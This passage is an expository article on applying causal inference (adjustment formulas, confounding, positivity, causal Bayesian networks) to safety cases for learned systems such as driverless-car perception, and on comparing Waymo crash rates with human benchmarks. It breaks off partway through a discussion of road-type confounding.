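# Causal inference in the safety assurance of learned systems

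## What safety assurance asks of a learned component, and what causal inference adds

Safety assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what happens when somebody changes something, which often differs from what correlations in the data suggest. Both apply to systems such as driverless cars and automated drug dosing, in which some part has learned its behaviour from data. Much of the evidence about such systems comes from operating records and simulation, and in either one a correlation can be mistaken for a cause.

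### The safety case and the learned component

Safety engineers usually set out their argument in a safety case. The British defence standard, quoted in the Ministry of Defence's online guidance (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024), defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The environment matters because brakes that are safe on a dry track may be unsafe on ice. Rules for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless cars, which also requires them. The regulation centres on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated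 Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A safety case starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a proof. Engineers write their assumptions beside the claims that depend on them. For ordinary software, the narrow claims follow the specification, which states what each function should do, and the evidence shows that the function does it.

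A learned component has no complete specification of that kind. Engineers use learning because nobody can write rules for what a stop sign looks like in every light and at every angle, so they train the component on example images instead. Gaps and errors in those examples lead to faults in the component's behaviour, and training the same design twice can produce two different models. Engineers also cannot test every input, since a single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values.

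AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, attempts to build a safety case anyway. It has six stages, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with a stop-sign detector. Engineers first identify a hazard for the whole vehicle, in this case that a missed sign may send the car into a junction at speed. From this they derive a requirement that the detector find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They then translate the requirement into a score that the learned model must reach, and specify the ranges of rain, fog and glare over which it must do so. Later stages cover the data, the training, verification by people independent of the developers, and installation and monitoring in the real vehicle. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and a failure at a late stage sends the engineers back to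 an earlier one.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, though one group has applied it to a learned policy for treating sepsis. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to components that learn by trial and error. Such a component generates its own data as it acts, usually in a simulator, so the paper replaces AMLAS's fixed data sets with plans for training, testing and verification.

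In both versions the data should be accurate, balanced, complete in coverage, and relevant to the operating environment. A data set can meet these sensible demands and still mislead about a cause. For example, accurate and wide-ranging hospital records may show that patients on the highest doses die most often, because doctors gave those doses to the sickest patients. Paterson and colleagues themselves list how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective among their open questions. Causal inference supplies part of what is missing by explaining how the actions in the data came about and what follows from that.

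### Three kinds of question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) associates them with seeing, doing and imagining.

Association concerns how often things occur together, such as how often cars crash while a driver-assistance system is on. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases in which x happened to hold. Intervention concerns what would follow from an action, such as how often cars would crash if every driver had the system on. It is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x from outside. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a car that crashed with the system off would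 still have crashed with it on.

Most claims in a safety case are about interventions, even if they aren't worded that way. Approving a component means giving it a task that a person or an older system used to do, and the claim is about what will happen after that change. Accident investigators also need the counterfactual level.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every system, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost", data from one level leave questions at a higher level unanswered. Suppose, for example, that crashes are rarer with the assistance on. The system may prevent them, or drivers may switch it on mainly on motorways, where crashes are rare anyway. Both explanations could produce the same records. Another billion miles of driving by a large fleet would make the estimated crash rates more precise, but would not show which explanation is correct. To get from records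 to the effect of an action, an analyst has to add knowledge from outside the data about how the system works.

### Graphs, potential outcomes and adjustment

A causal graph represents that knowledge as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. In the driving example, let X be the assistance system (on or off), Y a crash and Z the type of road. Z has an arrow to X, because drivers choose whether to use the system by road type, and another to Y, because some roads are more dangerous. X also has an arrow to Y, and the question is how strong that effect is. Z is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y that would make them correlate even if the system did nothing.

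Setting X from outside removes the arrow from Z to X, since the road no longer affects whether the system is on. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter, start from this altered graph and point out that two quantities are the same in it as before. One is the mix of roads, P(z), which nobody has touched. The other is the chance of a crash for a given road and setting, P(Y | x, z), because the car responds to its circumstances in the same way whether a driver chose them or an experimenter imposed them. In the altered graph X and Z are also independent, so the average over roads is simply

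P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

with the sum running over all values of Z. This is the adjustment formula. The raw crash rate among cars with setting x can be written almost identically, as Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z | x), and the whole difference lies in the last factor. The raw rate weights each road by how common it is among cars with that setting. The formula weights it by how common it is overall.

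The correction can remove an apparent effect entirely. In an invented data set in Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), seven of thirteen heart-transplant patients die, against three of seven patients without a transplant, so transplants appear to raise the risk of death by about a quarter. But a larger share of the transplant patients were in critical condition. Death rates with and without a transplant are equal among critical patients (two in three) and among the rest (one in four), so the formula gives 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.5 for both treatments, which means the transplant has no effect on the risk of death.

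Inverse probability weighting is often used to evaluate treatment policies, and Hernán and Robins prove that it is equivalent to the adjustment formula. It weights each case by the inverse of the probability of the action that case received. If critical patients had a 75% chance of a transplant, each one who received it counts as 1/0.75, or about 1.33 patients.

The other common framework for causal inference is potential outcomes, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without, but the records can contain only one. The effect on a single patient therefore can't be observed, so analysts usually estimate the average causal effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. This is the difference between the mean outcomes under the interventions do(X = 1) and do(X = 0). *Causal Reasoning in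 Software Quality Assurance* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) treats potential outcomes and structural causal models (causal graphs with an equation for each variable) as logically equivalent for counterfactual questions. It reviews 86 papers that apply causal reasoning to software quality, almost 70% of them from 2021 or later, and finds that software engineers prefer Pearl's graphs, probably because they are easier to understand.

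### When the formula holds

Anyone can compute the right-hand side of the adjustment formula from a table of data, but whether the result equals the effect of an intervention depends on conditions that are mostly not recorded in the table.

First, Z has to contain the right variables, which an analyst can check by applying Pearl's back-door criterion to the graph. Z must include nothing that X affects, and it must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Adjusting for more variables is therefore not always better. If automatic braking prevents crashes by reducing speed, comparing only cars that reached the same speed after braking removes the benefit the analyst wants to measure. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can also create a correlation between them where there was none.

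The records must also include the right variables. Suppose, in an example from Hernán and Robins, that doctors prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers and nobody recorded who smoked. Even after adjustment for everything else, the transplant will look better than it is. This is unmeasured confounding, and no test on the data can rule it out. Such a test would have to check that treated and untreated patients with the same Z would have fared equally well under the same treatment, but the data can't show how untreated patients would have fared with a transplant or treated patients without one. Measuring more variables makes it more plausible that no confounding remains, but can't confirm it.

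A sensitivity analysis calculates how strongly a hidden confounder would have to influence both the action and the outcome to overturn the conclusion. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends such an analysis for medical data. It gives domain experts a specific number to dispute, which seems about as much as one can hope for. In some graphs, the effect of X can be recovered despite the hidden confounder. The "front-door" formula of Pearl, Glymour and Jewell does this if all of the effect passes through a measured intermediate variable that the confounder does not directly influence, but few real systems meet these conditions.

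Positivity requires that every action under comparison was sometimes taken in every kind of situation, so P(x | z) must be greater than zero wherever P(z) is. If it fails, there are no cases from which to estimate P(Y | x, z), and the formula is undefined. A near failure is almost as troublesome. If a patient had a 1% chance of the treatment they received, inverse probability weighting counts them as a hundred patients. These problems arise constantly in safety questions because competent people avoid actions that look dangerous. The records therefore contain little or nothing about what those actions would lead to, but a learned component may choose them.

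Violations of positivity, at least, can show up in the data. Tjandra and colleagues suggest training a model to predict who received the treatment. If it predicts almost perfectly, the treated and untreated groups contain few comparable patients. They also recommend consulting the people who made the treatment decisions, since they know which options were never really available.

The action needs a clear definition. "Automated driving on" may cover several software versions, and an average over them may not describe any version a company wants to approve. Hernán and Robins treat a clear definition as a separate condition, and concede that experts can judge whether a definition is precise enough only by agreement among themselves.

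Finally, the graph does not have to be complete, and a mistake that leaves the back-door paths unchanged does no harm, but a reversed arrow can invalidate the analysis. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell compare a drug trial in which Z is the patient's sex, which influences who takes the drug, with one in which Z is blood pressure after treatment, which the drug influences. The analyst should adjust for Z in the first case but not in the second, and cannot tell from the data alone which case applies. Data can sometimes refute a graph. For example, if the graph implies that two different sets of variables are each sufficient for adjustment, but adjusting for them gives different answers, the graph is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a wrong graph can also pass this test.

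### Recorded and simulated evidence

Operating records are valuable because they include real conditions that no engineer thought to test, such as odd weather, worn tyres and unusual patients. But the people or machines that chose the recorded actions were responding to circumstances, often the same ones that affected the outcome. Records can therefore suffer from confounding and failures of positivity. They also contain only what somebody thought to store.

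A simulator has neither of these difficulties. An engineer can run the same scene twice with one thing changed, which is literally do(x), and can try actions that nobody would permit on a road or a hospital ward. Every variable in the simulation can be measured. The engineer can even compute counterfactuals, by restoring the exact conditions of a crash and changing when the vehicle brakes.

The drawback of simulation is that every answer is about the simulated world. In causal terms, a simulator is a fully specified structural causal model. Bareinboim and colleagues grant that a person who knows the true mechanisms can answer any causal question by simulating them, and they think that parts of physics and molecular biology come close to having this knowledge. They call obtaining such a model "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings, and they single out complex phenomena involving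 humans as especially hard. On this view, a simulation of a car's braking distance deserves more trust than a simulation of the pedestrian in front of it or of a patient's response to a drug.

Imrie and colleagues state the same concern as requirements. A simulator used for training must reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating environment, and the inputs it feeds to the component must resemble those of the deployed system. They also expect some gap between simulation and reality to remain, which may call for further training on the physical machine. A less obvious danger arises if the simulator was fitted to operating records. Its builders may have built the confounding in those records into its mechanisms, and do(x) in the simulator then returns the same mistaken answer as the records, but it looks like an experimental result.

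Regulators want both kinds of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed United Nations technical regulation on automated driving, which would require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing and to document a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises draft guidance on how to establish that a simulation is credible. The natural check is to compare simulated outcomes with recorded ones, but the result is hard to interpret when the records are confounded, because even a perfect simulator's outcome under do(x) should then differ from the outcome among recorded cases with x. A mismatch may therefore come from the confounding or from an error in the simulator, and a match may be coincidental.

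### What a randomised trial would settle

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which action. This removes every arrow into X in the real world, not just in the causal diagram. Confounders, including unmeasured ones, are then balanced between the groups apart from chance differences, so P(Y | do(x)) equals the observed P(Y | x). A large, well-run trial of a learned component would therefore establish its average effect for the version tested and the population enrolled, but generally not what would have happened to a particular patient or in a particular crash under a different action.

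Hernán and Robins write that randomised experiments are often "unethical, impractical, or untimely", and experiments on dangerous situations tend to be all three. It would be unethical to assign pedestrians at random to step in front of cars. The most important harms are also rare. If one trip in a million ends in a serious injury, a trial with 100,000 trips in each group will record no such injury in either group about four times out of five. A longer trial might not finish before the developer replaces the software. Researchers can randomise milder things, such as near misses or encounters with dummies on a test track, but they must then argue that the milder outcome is evidence about the serious one.

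Tjandra and colleagues conclude that causal results from observational data are hypotheses, which researchers should then test in trials or against known biological mechanisms. Such tests are often feasible in medicine. For a rare crash, the trial may never take place, and the people who approve the system have to decide with the hypothesis untested. A safety case can at least include the assumption of no unmeasured confounding next to the claim that depends on it, so that reviewers can challenge it.

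## A driving perception system: causal graphs compared with fault trees

A driverless car can fail to notice a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. A van may half hide the pedestrian, or the light may be poor for the camera. ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these hazards and requires manufacturers to identify and evaluate triggering conditions, such as rain, glare or an obstructed view, that expose a weakness in the design. To evaluate a condition, an engineer has to know how many missed objects it causes, which may differ from the number missed while it is present.

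Engineers often analyse such failures with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of basic events. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different tool, the causal Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a loop-free graph with a table for each variable, which lists the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network need not run from cause to effect, so an arrow from missed objects to the light level would fit the records as well as one in the other direction. In a causal Bayesian network every arrow runs from cause to effect, so an analyst can also compute the result of do(x) from the same tables.

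Nyberg (2013) had already used causal Bayesian networks to model how failures spread, in *Failure Propagation Modelling for Safety Analysis Using Causal Bayesian Networks*, and conceded that Bayesian networks are no easier to build than fault trees. Gansch and colleagues add causal measures for ranking triggering conditions and compare them with the measures that fault-tree analysts use.

### Bright scenes and missed objects

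The paper's introductory example has three variables: weather, luminance (the light intensity of an object) and whether a camera-based detector misses the object. Weather affects both luminance and the miss rate, so it confounds the effect of luminance on misses. In the paper's tables, 60% of scenes are sunny, 30% rainy and 10% snowy. Luminance is high in 55% of the sunny scenes, 20% of the rainy ones and 10% of the snowy ones. At high luminance, the detector misses 4% of objects in sun, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow.

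It follows that 82.5% of the scenes that happen to be bright are sunny, 15% are rainy and 2.5% are snowy. The miss rate in those scenes is

P(miss | high) = 0.825 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.025 × 0.105 ≈ 4.76%

If somebody made every scene bright, the weather would keep its usual proportions, and the adjustment formula gives

P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 5.85%

The overall miss rate is 5.5%, so high luminance goes with fewer misses but causes more of them. The same calculation for the other two levels changes their order as well:

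| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the records, perception looks very poor in dark scenes mostly because so many of them are snowy. (The paper's tables give 5.75% for imposed low luminance, so the 4.76% on the conference slides of Gansch and colleagues is a slip.)

Suppose an engineer wants to add software that changes the brightness of each picture before the detector receives it. The observed rates would lead the engineer to make pictures brighter. Gansch and colleagues calculate that this raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Their printed table for this design lacks the row for medium brightness, but 5.66% follows if the software turns half of the medium pictures into bright ones. The imposed rates favour medium brightness, so a design based on them changes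 40% of the bright pictures and 10% of the dark ones to medium, and the miss rate falls to 5.39%. Per 100,000 objects, the first design adds about 160 misses and the second prevents about 110. Software that always achieved medium brightness would reach a miss rate of 5.10%.

The calculation uses the same table of miss rates for natural luminance and for brightness set by software. This is a strong assumption, because a picture taken in poor light contains more noise, and brightening it in software amplifies that noise. Engineers could also catch this particular mistake without causal theory, by running the detector on the same recorded pictures with and without the correction. The theory is more useful for conditions they can't change as easily, such as how much of a pedestrian is visible.

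### What a fault tree assumes

The paper's main example is a perception system with two sensors that work on different principles. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and sensor 2 with distant objects in dense traffic. A fusion step combines their results. The paper considers the failure in which the combined system misses an object.

To build a fault tree, an analyst puts this failure at the top and works down through logic gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. The tree ends in base events, which the analyst assumes are independent. In the example, 20% of objects are small and 10% are largely occluded. If these conditions are independent, at least one holds for 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of objects.

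Fault-tree analysts rank base events with importance measures such as the risk reduction worth, which is the probability of the top failure divided by its probability when the base event is absent. Without small objects, only the 10% of objects that are largely occluded would make sensor 1 fail, so small objects have a risk reduction worth of 28/10 = 2.8. Occlusion has a worth of 28/20 = 1.4. The worth is infinite for both dense traffic and distance, because sensor 2 fails in this tree only if traffic is dense and the object is far away, and the whole system fails only if both sensors do. If either condition were removed, the system would never miss an object, which is implausible for a real car.

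Nothing in a fault tree causes a base event, so an intervention on one has no incoming arrows to cut. If the base events are independent, P(Y | X = x) therefore equals P(Y | do(X = x)) for a base event X, and analysts can interpret the importance measures causally without invoking causal inference.

On a road, traffic density, object size and occlusion are not independent. Vehicles in dense traffic hide one another and whatever is behind them, and small objects are easier to hide than large ones. Gansch and colleagues' network therefore has arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion. It also has three levels for each of these variables, where the fault tree has two, and uses probabilities instead of strict gates. If both sensors miss an object, the combined system misses it 95% of the time. If only one sensor does, the system misses it once in 10,000 times. With these probabilities,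 the system misses about 1.86 objects in 10,000.

The dependence of occlusion on traffic density adds little to that total. If occlusion were just as common but independent of traffic density, the tables would give 1.76 misses in 10,000. The dependence has a larger effect on the ranking of causes.

### Ranking the causes

Birnbaum importance is another standard measure. For independent events, it is the difference between the probability of failure when the event occurs and when it does not. For heavy occlusion, Gansch and colleagues report 3.36 in 10,000 in the fault tree and 4.39 in 10,000 in the network. The network value would make heavy occlusion the most important of the four conditions. They attribute the increase to confounding by traffic density.

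The value of 4.39 is a difference between observed miss rates, but the paper's tables can also be used to calculate a causal difference. Of the largely occluded objects, 62% are in dense traffic, compared with 40% of all objects, and 34% are small, compared with 20%, so many of them would have been hard to detect anyway. If heavy occlusion were imposed on objects regardless of their size and surroundings, the difference would be only about 2.2 in 10,000, the smallest of the four. An engineer who relied on the observed figure would work on occlusion first, although it should come last according to the causal figures from the same network.

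For this reason the paper defines measures that use interventions. Each compares a state x with a reference state x_ref that stands for normal conditions, such as no occlusion. The average causal effect is the miss rate under do(X = x) minus the miss rate under do(X = x_ref), and the relative causal effect (RCE) is the first rate divided by the second. For heavy occlusion the RCE is 3.95, since the system misses 3.7 objects in 10,000 when heavy occlusion is imposed and 0.94 in 10,000 when its absence is imposed. The ratio of the observed miss rates is about 7.8, almost twice as large.

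A condition can have a large effect and still matter little because it is rare. The interventional risk reduction worth takes frequency into account:

IRRW = P(Y) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

This is the factor by which misses would fall if engineers could always keep X in its reference state. The ordinary risk reduction worth (RRW) has P(Y | X = x_ref) in the denominator.

| Condition | RCE of its worst state | RRW | IRRW |
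|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Object distance | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Occlusion | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Object size | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The occlusion row compares the present situation with one in which nothing is occluded. Eliminating occlusion would prevent 60% of misses based on the observed figure and 49% based on the causal figure. For eliminating only heavy occlusion, the paper's values are 1.33 (observed) and 1.20 (causal).

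In the other three rows, RRW and IRRW agree because the network has no arrows into those variables. The causal measures therefore correct one condition out of four, and which one depends entirely on the arrows the experts drew. If they had added a variable for the type of road, with arrows to traffic density and object distance, the rows for those two variables could have changed as well.

### Pairs of conditions and separate paths

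Fault-tree analysts look for cut sets, combinations of base events that together produce the failure. The equivalent in the network is to impose two conditions at once and divide the resulting miss rate by the rate with both in their reference states. Heavy occlusion in dense traffic has the highest ratio, 32.1. Occlusion impairs sensor 1 and dense traffic impairs sensor 2, and the fusion step behaves almost like an AND gate, so a pair that impairs both sensors raises the miss rate most. Gansch and colleagues conclude that the fusion step is the most critical component, and they recommend strengthening the perception algorithms against heavy occlusion in dense traffic and small objects in dense traffic, the two pairs with the highest ratios.

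That advice looks less clear when one computes the miss rates behind the ratios from the paper's tables:

| Conditions imposed | Ratio to reference | Misses per 10,000 | Misses per 10,000 in reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy occlusion, dense traffic | 32.1 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| Small object, dense traffic | 26.4 | 8.9 | 0.34 |
| Dense traffic, distant object | 23.0 | 10.0 | 0.43 |
| Heavy occlusion, distant object | 20.3 | 8.5 | 0.42 |
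| Small object, distant object | 14.3 | 10.0 | 0.70 |

The pair with the highest ratio has the lowest miss rate of the five. Its ratio is high mainly because the system does so well on unoccluded objects in light traffic. A safety requirement usually limits how often the system may miss something, and by that standard small or distant objects deserve at least as much attention. (A full ranking would also need to include how often each pair occurs and how dangerous a miss is at that distance.)

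Dense traffic can cause a miss by hiding the object from sensor 1 or by disturbing sensor 2 directly. To separate these effects, the paper uses path-specific effects, which set traffic density to two values at the same time. For example, to find the effect through sensor 2, an analyst sets traffic density to high in the table for sensor 2 and to low in the table for occlusion. No experiment on a real road could do this, since the same traffic surrounds both sensors. The effect is therefore counterfactual, but the analyst can still compute it from the network because the two paths start with different arrows from traffic density and the graph contains no hidden confounders.

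Going from light to dense traffic adds 3.47 misses per 10,000 in total. The path through sensor 2 alone produces 82% of that increase, and the path through occlusion alone 2%. The remaining 15% or so arises only when dense traffic acts along both paths, because a miss usually requires both sensors to fail. Preventing traffic from increasing occlusion would therefore remove about 18% of the effect, while making sensor 2 immune to traffic density would remove 98%. This is probably the most practical result in the paper, since an engineer can use it to decide which sensor to work on and couldn't do so from an overall effect or a correlation.

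### Causal relations behind dangerous traffic

Several members of the team had earlier applied causal graphs to whole traffic situations in a preprint, *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022). Koopmann, Putze and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *IEEE Access*. Both papers concern criticality, which is roughly the combined risk to everyone involved if a traffic situation continues. The aim is to find factors associated with high criticality, determine which of them cause it, and derive safety principles, which are rules that reduce the danger by acting on a known cause.

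The main example is low friction between tyres and road, defined in the preprint as a friction coefficient of at most 0.4. Koopmann and colleagues first fix a context, because a graph of everything that could matter in every situation would be unmanageable. Here one automated vehicle is on a curve or at a junction, and no other vehicle influences what it does. The graph leads from causes such as weather, ice, road surface and tyre condition to friction, and from there to a measure of danger. The measure combines the Brake Threat Number, the braking that the driving task requires divided by the braking available, with an equivalent number for steering. (The journal version uses only the Brake Threat Number.)

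Software then searches the graph for a set of variables sufficient for adjustment. It finds nine: the temperature, pressure, type and wet grip of the tyres, and the vehicle's speed, slip angle, wheel slip, planned steering and planned acceleration. Most of these are available from sensors or the planning software. Weather is an important cause of low friction, but it is not in the set because, according to the graph, the nine variables already block every back-door path. An engineer can thus decide what to record before any test drive, but the list will be too short if the graph omits a path.

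One safety principle in this example is that the vehicle must not operate when precipitation is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is at or below 0 °C. Koopmann and colleagues contrast it with a general rule to stay at least five metres from other road users. The distance rule may lower the average threat number, but it doesn't protect a car alone on an icy bend. It also wouldn't support a claim in a safety case that the vehicle can deal with ice, whereas a rule derived from the causes of low friction could.

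Nobody has yet put numbers on the friction graph in the preprint, where quantification is left for future work. Koopmann and colleagues demonstrate their measures on a toy model of heavy rain and braking distance instead. In it, imposing heavy rain raises the chance of a long braking distance from 40% to 60%, an average causal effect of 0.2 and a relative effect of 1.5. A further measure, σ, expresses how much of the danger the factor explains:

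σ = 1 − E(φ | do(no heavy rain)) / E(φ)

where E(φ) is the mean of the danger measure φ, in this case the probability of a long braking distance. In the toy model σ is 0.14, so preventing heavy rain would remove about 14% of the long braking distances.

The toy model has two versions. One represents reality, and the other represents an expert's attempt to describe it, which gives heavy rain the wrong causes. Three measures compare the versions, and each is zero if they agree. The simplest, ρ₁, compares how often heavy rain occurs, and it is zero even though the expert's graph is wrong. ρ₂ also includes the statistical dependence between rain and its supposed causes, and its value of 0.0141 reveals the mistake. Statistical dependence does not determine the effects of interventions, so Koopmann and colleagues add ρ₃, which compares the strength of causal influences and equals 0.0181. ρ₃ does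 not fully solve the problem, because computing a causal influence from real data already requires a causal graph. The researchers present all three measures as guidance for experts and set no threshold for an acceptable model.

The data requirements are heavy because the recordings must include the danger measure, the factor under study and every variable in the adjustment set, with enough examples of rare combinations. Drones that film traffic, for instance, may record few scenes with rain or strong wind. The preprint allows such combinations to be more or less common in the data than on real roads. That works for estimating probabilities within each combination, but averaging an effect across combinations still requires weights that reflect real roads.

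Koopmann and colleagues want to build the graph from real recordings, because they know of no accepted way to show that a simulator is valid. Once the graph is established, simulation can test safety principles, and the graph helps to check the simulator. If ice affects friction in the graph, it must also affect friction in the simulation. If two sufficient adjustment sets give different estimates of the same effect in the simulated data, something in the simulation is probably wrong.

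### Evidence beyond the invented numbers

Gansch and colleagues state that their data do not come from a real perception system, though they consider the example close to realistic. Its exact percentages therefore illustrate the method and are not evidence about any car. In a real application, they would have experts draw the graph but would estimate the probabilities from data, because people's guesses about probabilities are prone to bias. Experts can also be wrong about the arrows. The paper leaves validation on a real system to future work, along with algorithms that learn or check parts of the graph from data. According to the conference slides, capturing rare events takes substantial data.

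Leaving out a common cause would be especially serious in a system with two sensors, because it makes the second sensor look more reliable at catching the first one's misses than it is. The network treats the two sensors' misses as independent once size, occlusion, traffic density and distance are known. Suppose that fog, which is not in the graph, affects one object in a thousand, and that each sensor then independently misses half of the affected objects. The system would miss about 2.4 more objects in 10,000, which is more than the total of 1.86 that the network predicts.

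The closest thing to a trial of the method is a simulation that predates the paper. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, a summer-school presentation (Neurohr, 2023), describes a car with a learned camera detector that meets a cyclist who ignores its right of way. The simulation used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 900 random combinations of speeds, positions, parked cars and weather. Neurohr measured danger by how hard the car would have to brake. Parked cars blocking the view increased the required braking by 2.01 m/s² (82%), and low light increased it by 0.85 m/s² (28%) compared with high light.

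Rain had almost no effect because CARLA did not model its influence. Neurohr concluded that the driving system fails in the simulation and that "the simulation fails regarding precipitation". A report that gave only the estimate would have made the car appear to cope well with rain. The trial also provides little evidence about confounding, because the computer chose the conditions at random.

Adee's thesis uses real sensor data and applies a Bayesian network to a system that detects vehicles with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. But Gansch and colleagues classify Adee's earlier papers on this approach as correlational because the papers use a causal graph without computing the effects of interventions.

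More recently, Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the software company Zenseact built a related network for camera errors to test driving software, described in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026). Many simulators give the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects. This network calculates the chance of each kind of error at every time step from conditions such as fog, rain and darkness, and randomly deletes, resizes, moves or merges objects in the list. The driving software reacts to the altered list, so an error can affect what the car does next.

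Fei and colleagues tested three scenarios. In darkness, the camera repeatedly lost a stationary car ahead, yet the vehicle braked almost exactly as it did with perfect sensing. Fog and rain made its acceleration uneven but hardly changed its speed. The effect was clearer in the third scenario, where a car ahead pulled out of the lane. The network sometimes merged that car with the vehicle beyond it into one wide object that seemed closer than it was, and the test vehicle braked unnecessarily. A short gap in detection may thus be harmless, unlike a misjudged position, so the rate of missed objects, the only outcome in Gansch and colleagues' example, is an incomplete measure of danger.

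The probabilities in this network come from physical relationships and engineering assumptions, such as that detection usually fails when contrast is less than three times the noise. Fei and colleagues write that including such errors significantly improves the match between simulation and physical tests, but in their three scenarios they compare simulated runs only with other simulated runs. They too leave calibration against real sensors to future work.

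No published study seems to have checked the interventional predictions of such a network on a real perception system. Engineers could run a modest check now by pasting obstructions into recorded images at random, counting the additional misses and comparing the increase with the network's prediction for do(occlusion). *CODIF* (Meszaros, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2025) takes a related approach, using counterfactual changes to data to estimate what influences perception. Pasted obstructions may not look like real ones to a learned detector, so a mismatch would need some interpretation, but the test would at least check the network against data from outside its own tables.

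## Driverless and human drivers compared: crash records and simulated crashes

The networks in the perception case predict missed objects, mostly from invented or assumed probabilities. For one complete learned driver, researchers can now count crashes instead. Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's public data hub. The hub compares its crashes per million miles with a human benchmark:

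| Outcome | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected from people | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are derived from the hub's rates and percentages. The Poisson intervals are calculated from those counts with the benchmark treated as exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

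Waymo also announced the result in the first row as 841 fewer crashes with injuries. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company had not presented its results this way before, though its headline misreports the 841 crashes as 841 injuries. The figure is a causal claim because it compares the number of crashes that happened with the number that would have happened if people had driven the same miles. Nobody observed the second number, so the claim is only as reliable as the method used to estimate it.

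### People on the same miles

Here the cause X is whether a human or a driverless system drives, and the outcome Y is whether a crash occurs. The confounders are features of the miles driven, such as road type, neighbourhood and time of day.

An invented example shows how much road type can affect the comparison. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets, and drive 75% of their miles on freeways. Their average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that works only on city streets and has 2.5 crashes per million miles has a rate 43% higher than that average, but 37.5% lower than the human rate on the same streets.

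The general correction divides driving into slices s, for example by road or neighbourhood, and calculates

matched benchmark = Σ_s w_s λ_s

where λ_s is the human crash rate in slice s and w_s is the share of the driverless fleet's miles in that slice. This is the adjustment formula with different weights. The earlier version averaged over all cases, but the question now concerns only the miles that the fleet drove, so those miles supply the weights. The choice makes positivity easier to satisfy, because the analyst needs human crash rates only where the fleet has been. It also limits the answer, which doesn't cover snow or any other conditions the fleet has not yet met.

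### Road, place, hour and vehicle

Road type is the easiest confounder to remove. The hub excludes freeways from both sides of the comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, does the same. In its data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements were on freeways.

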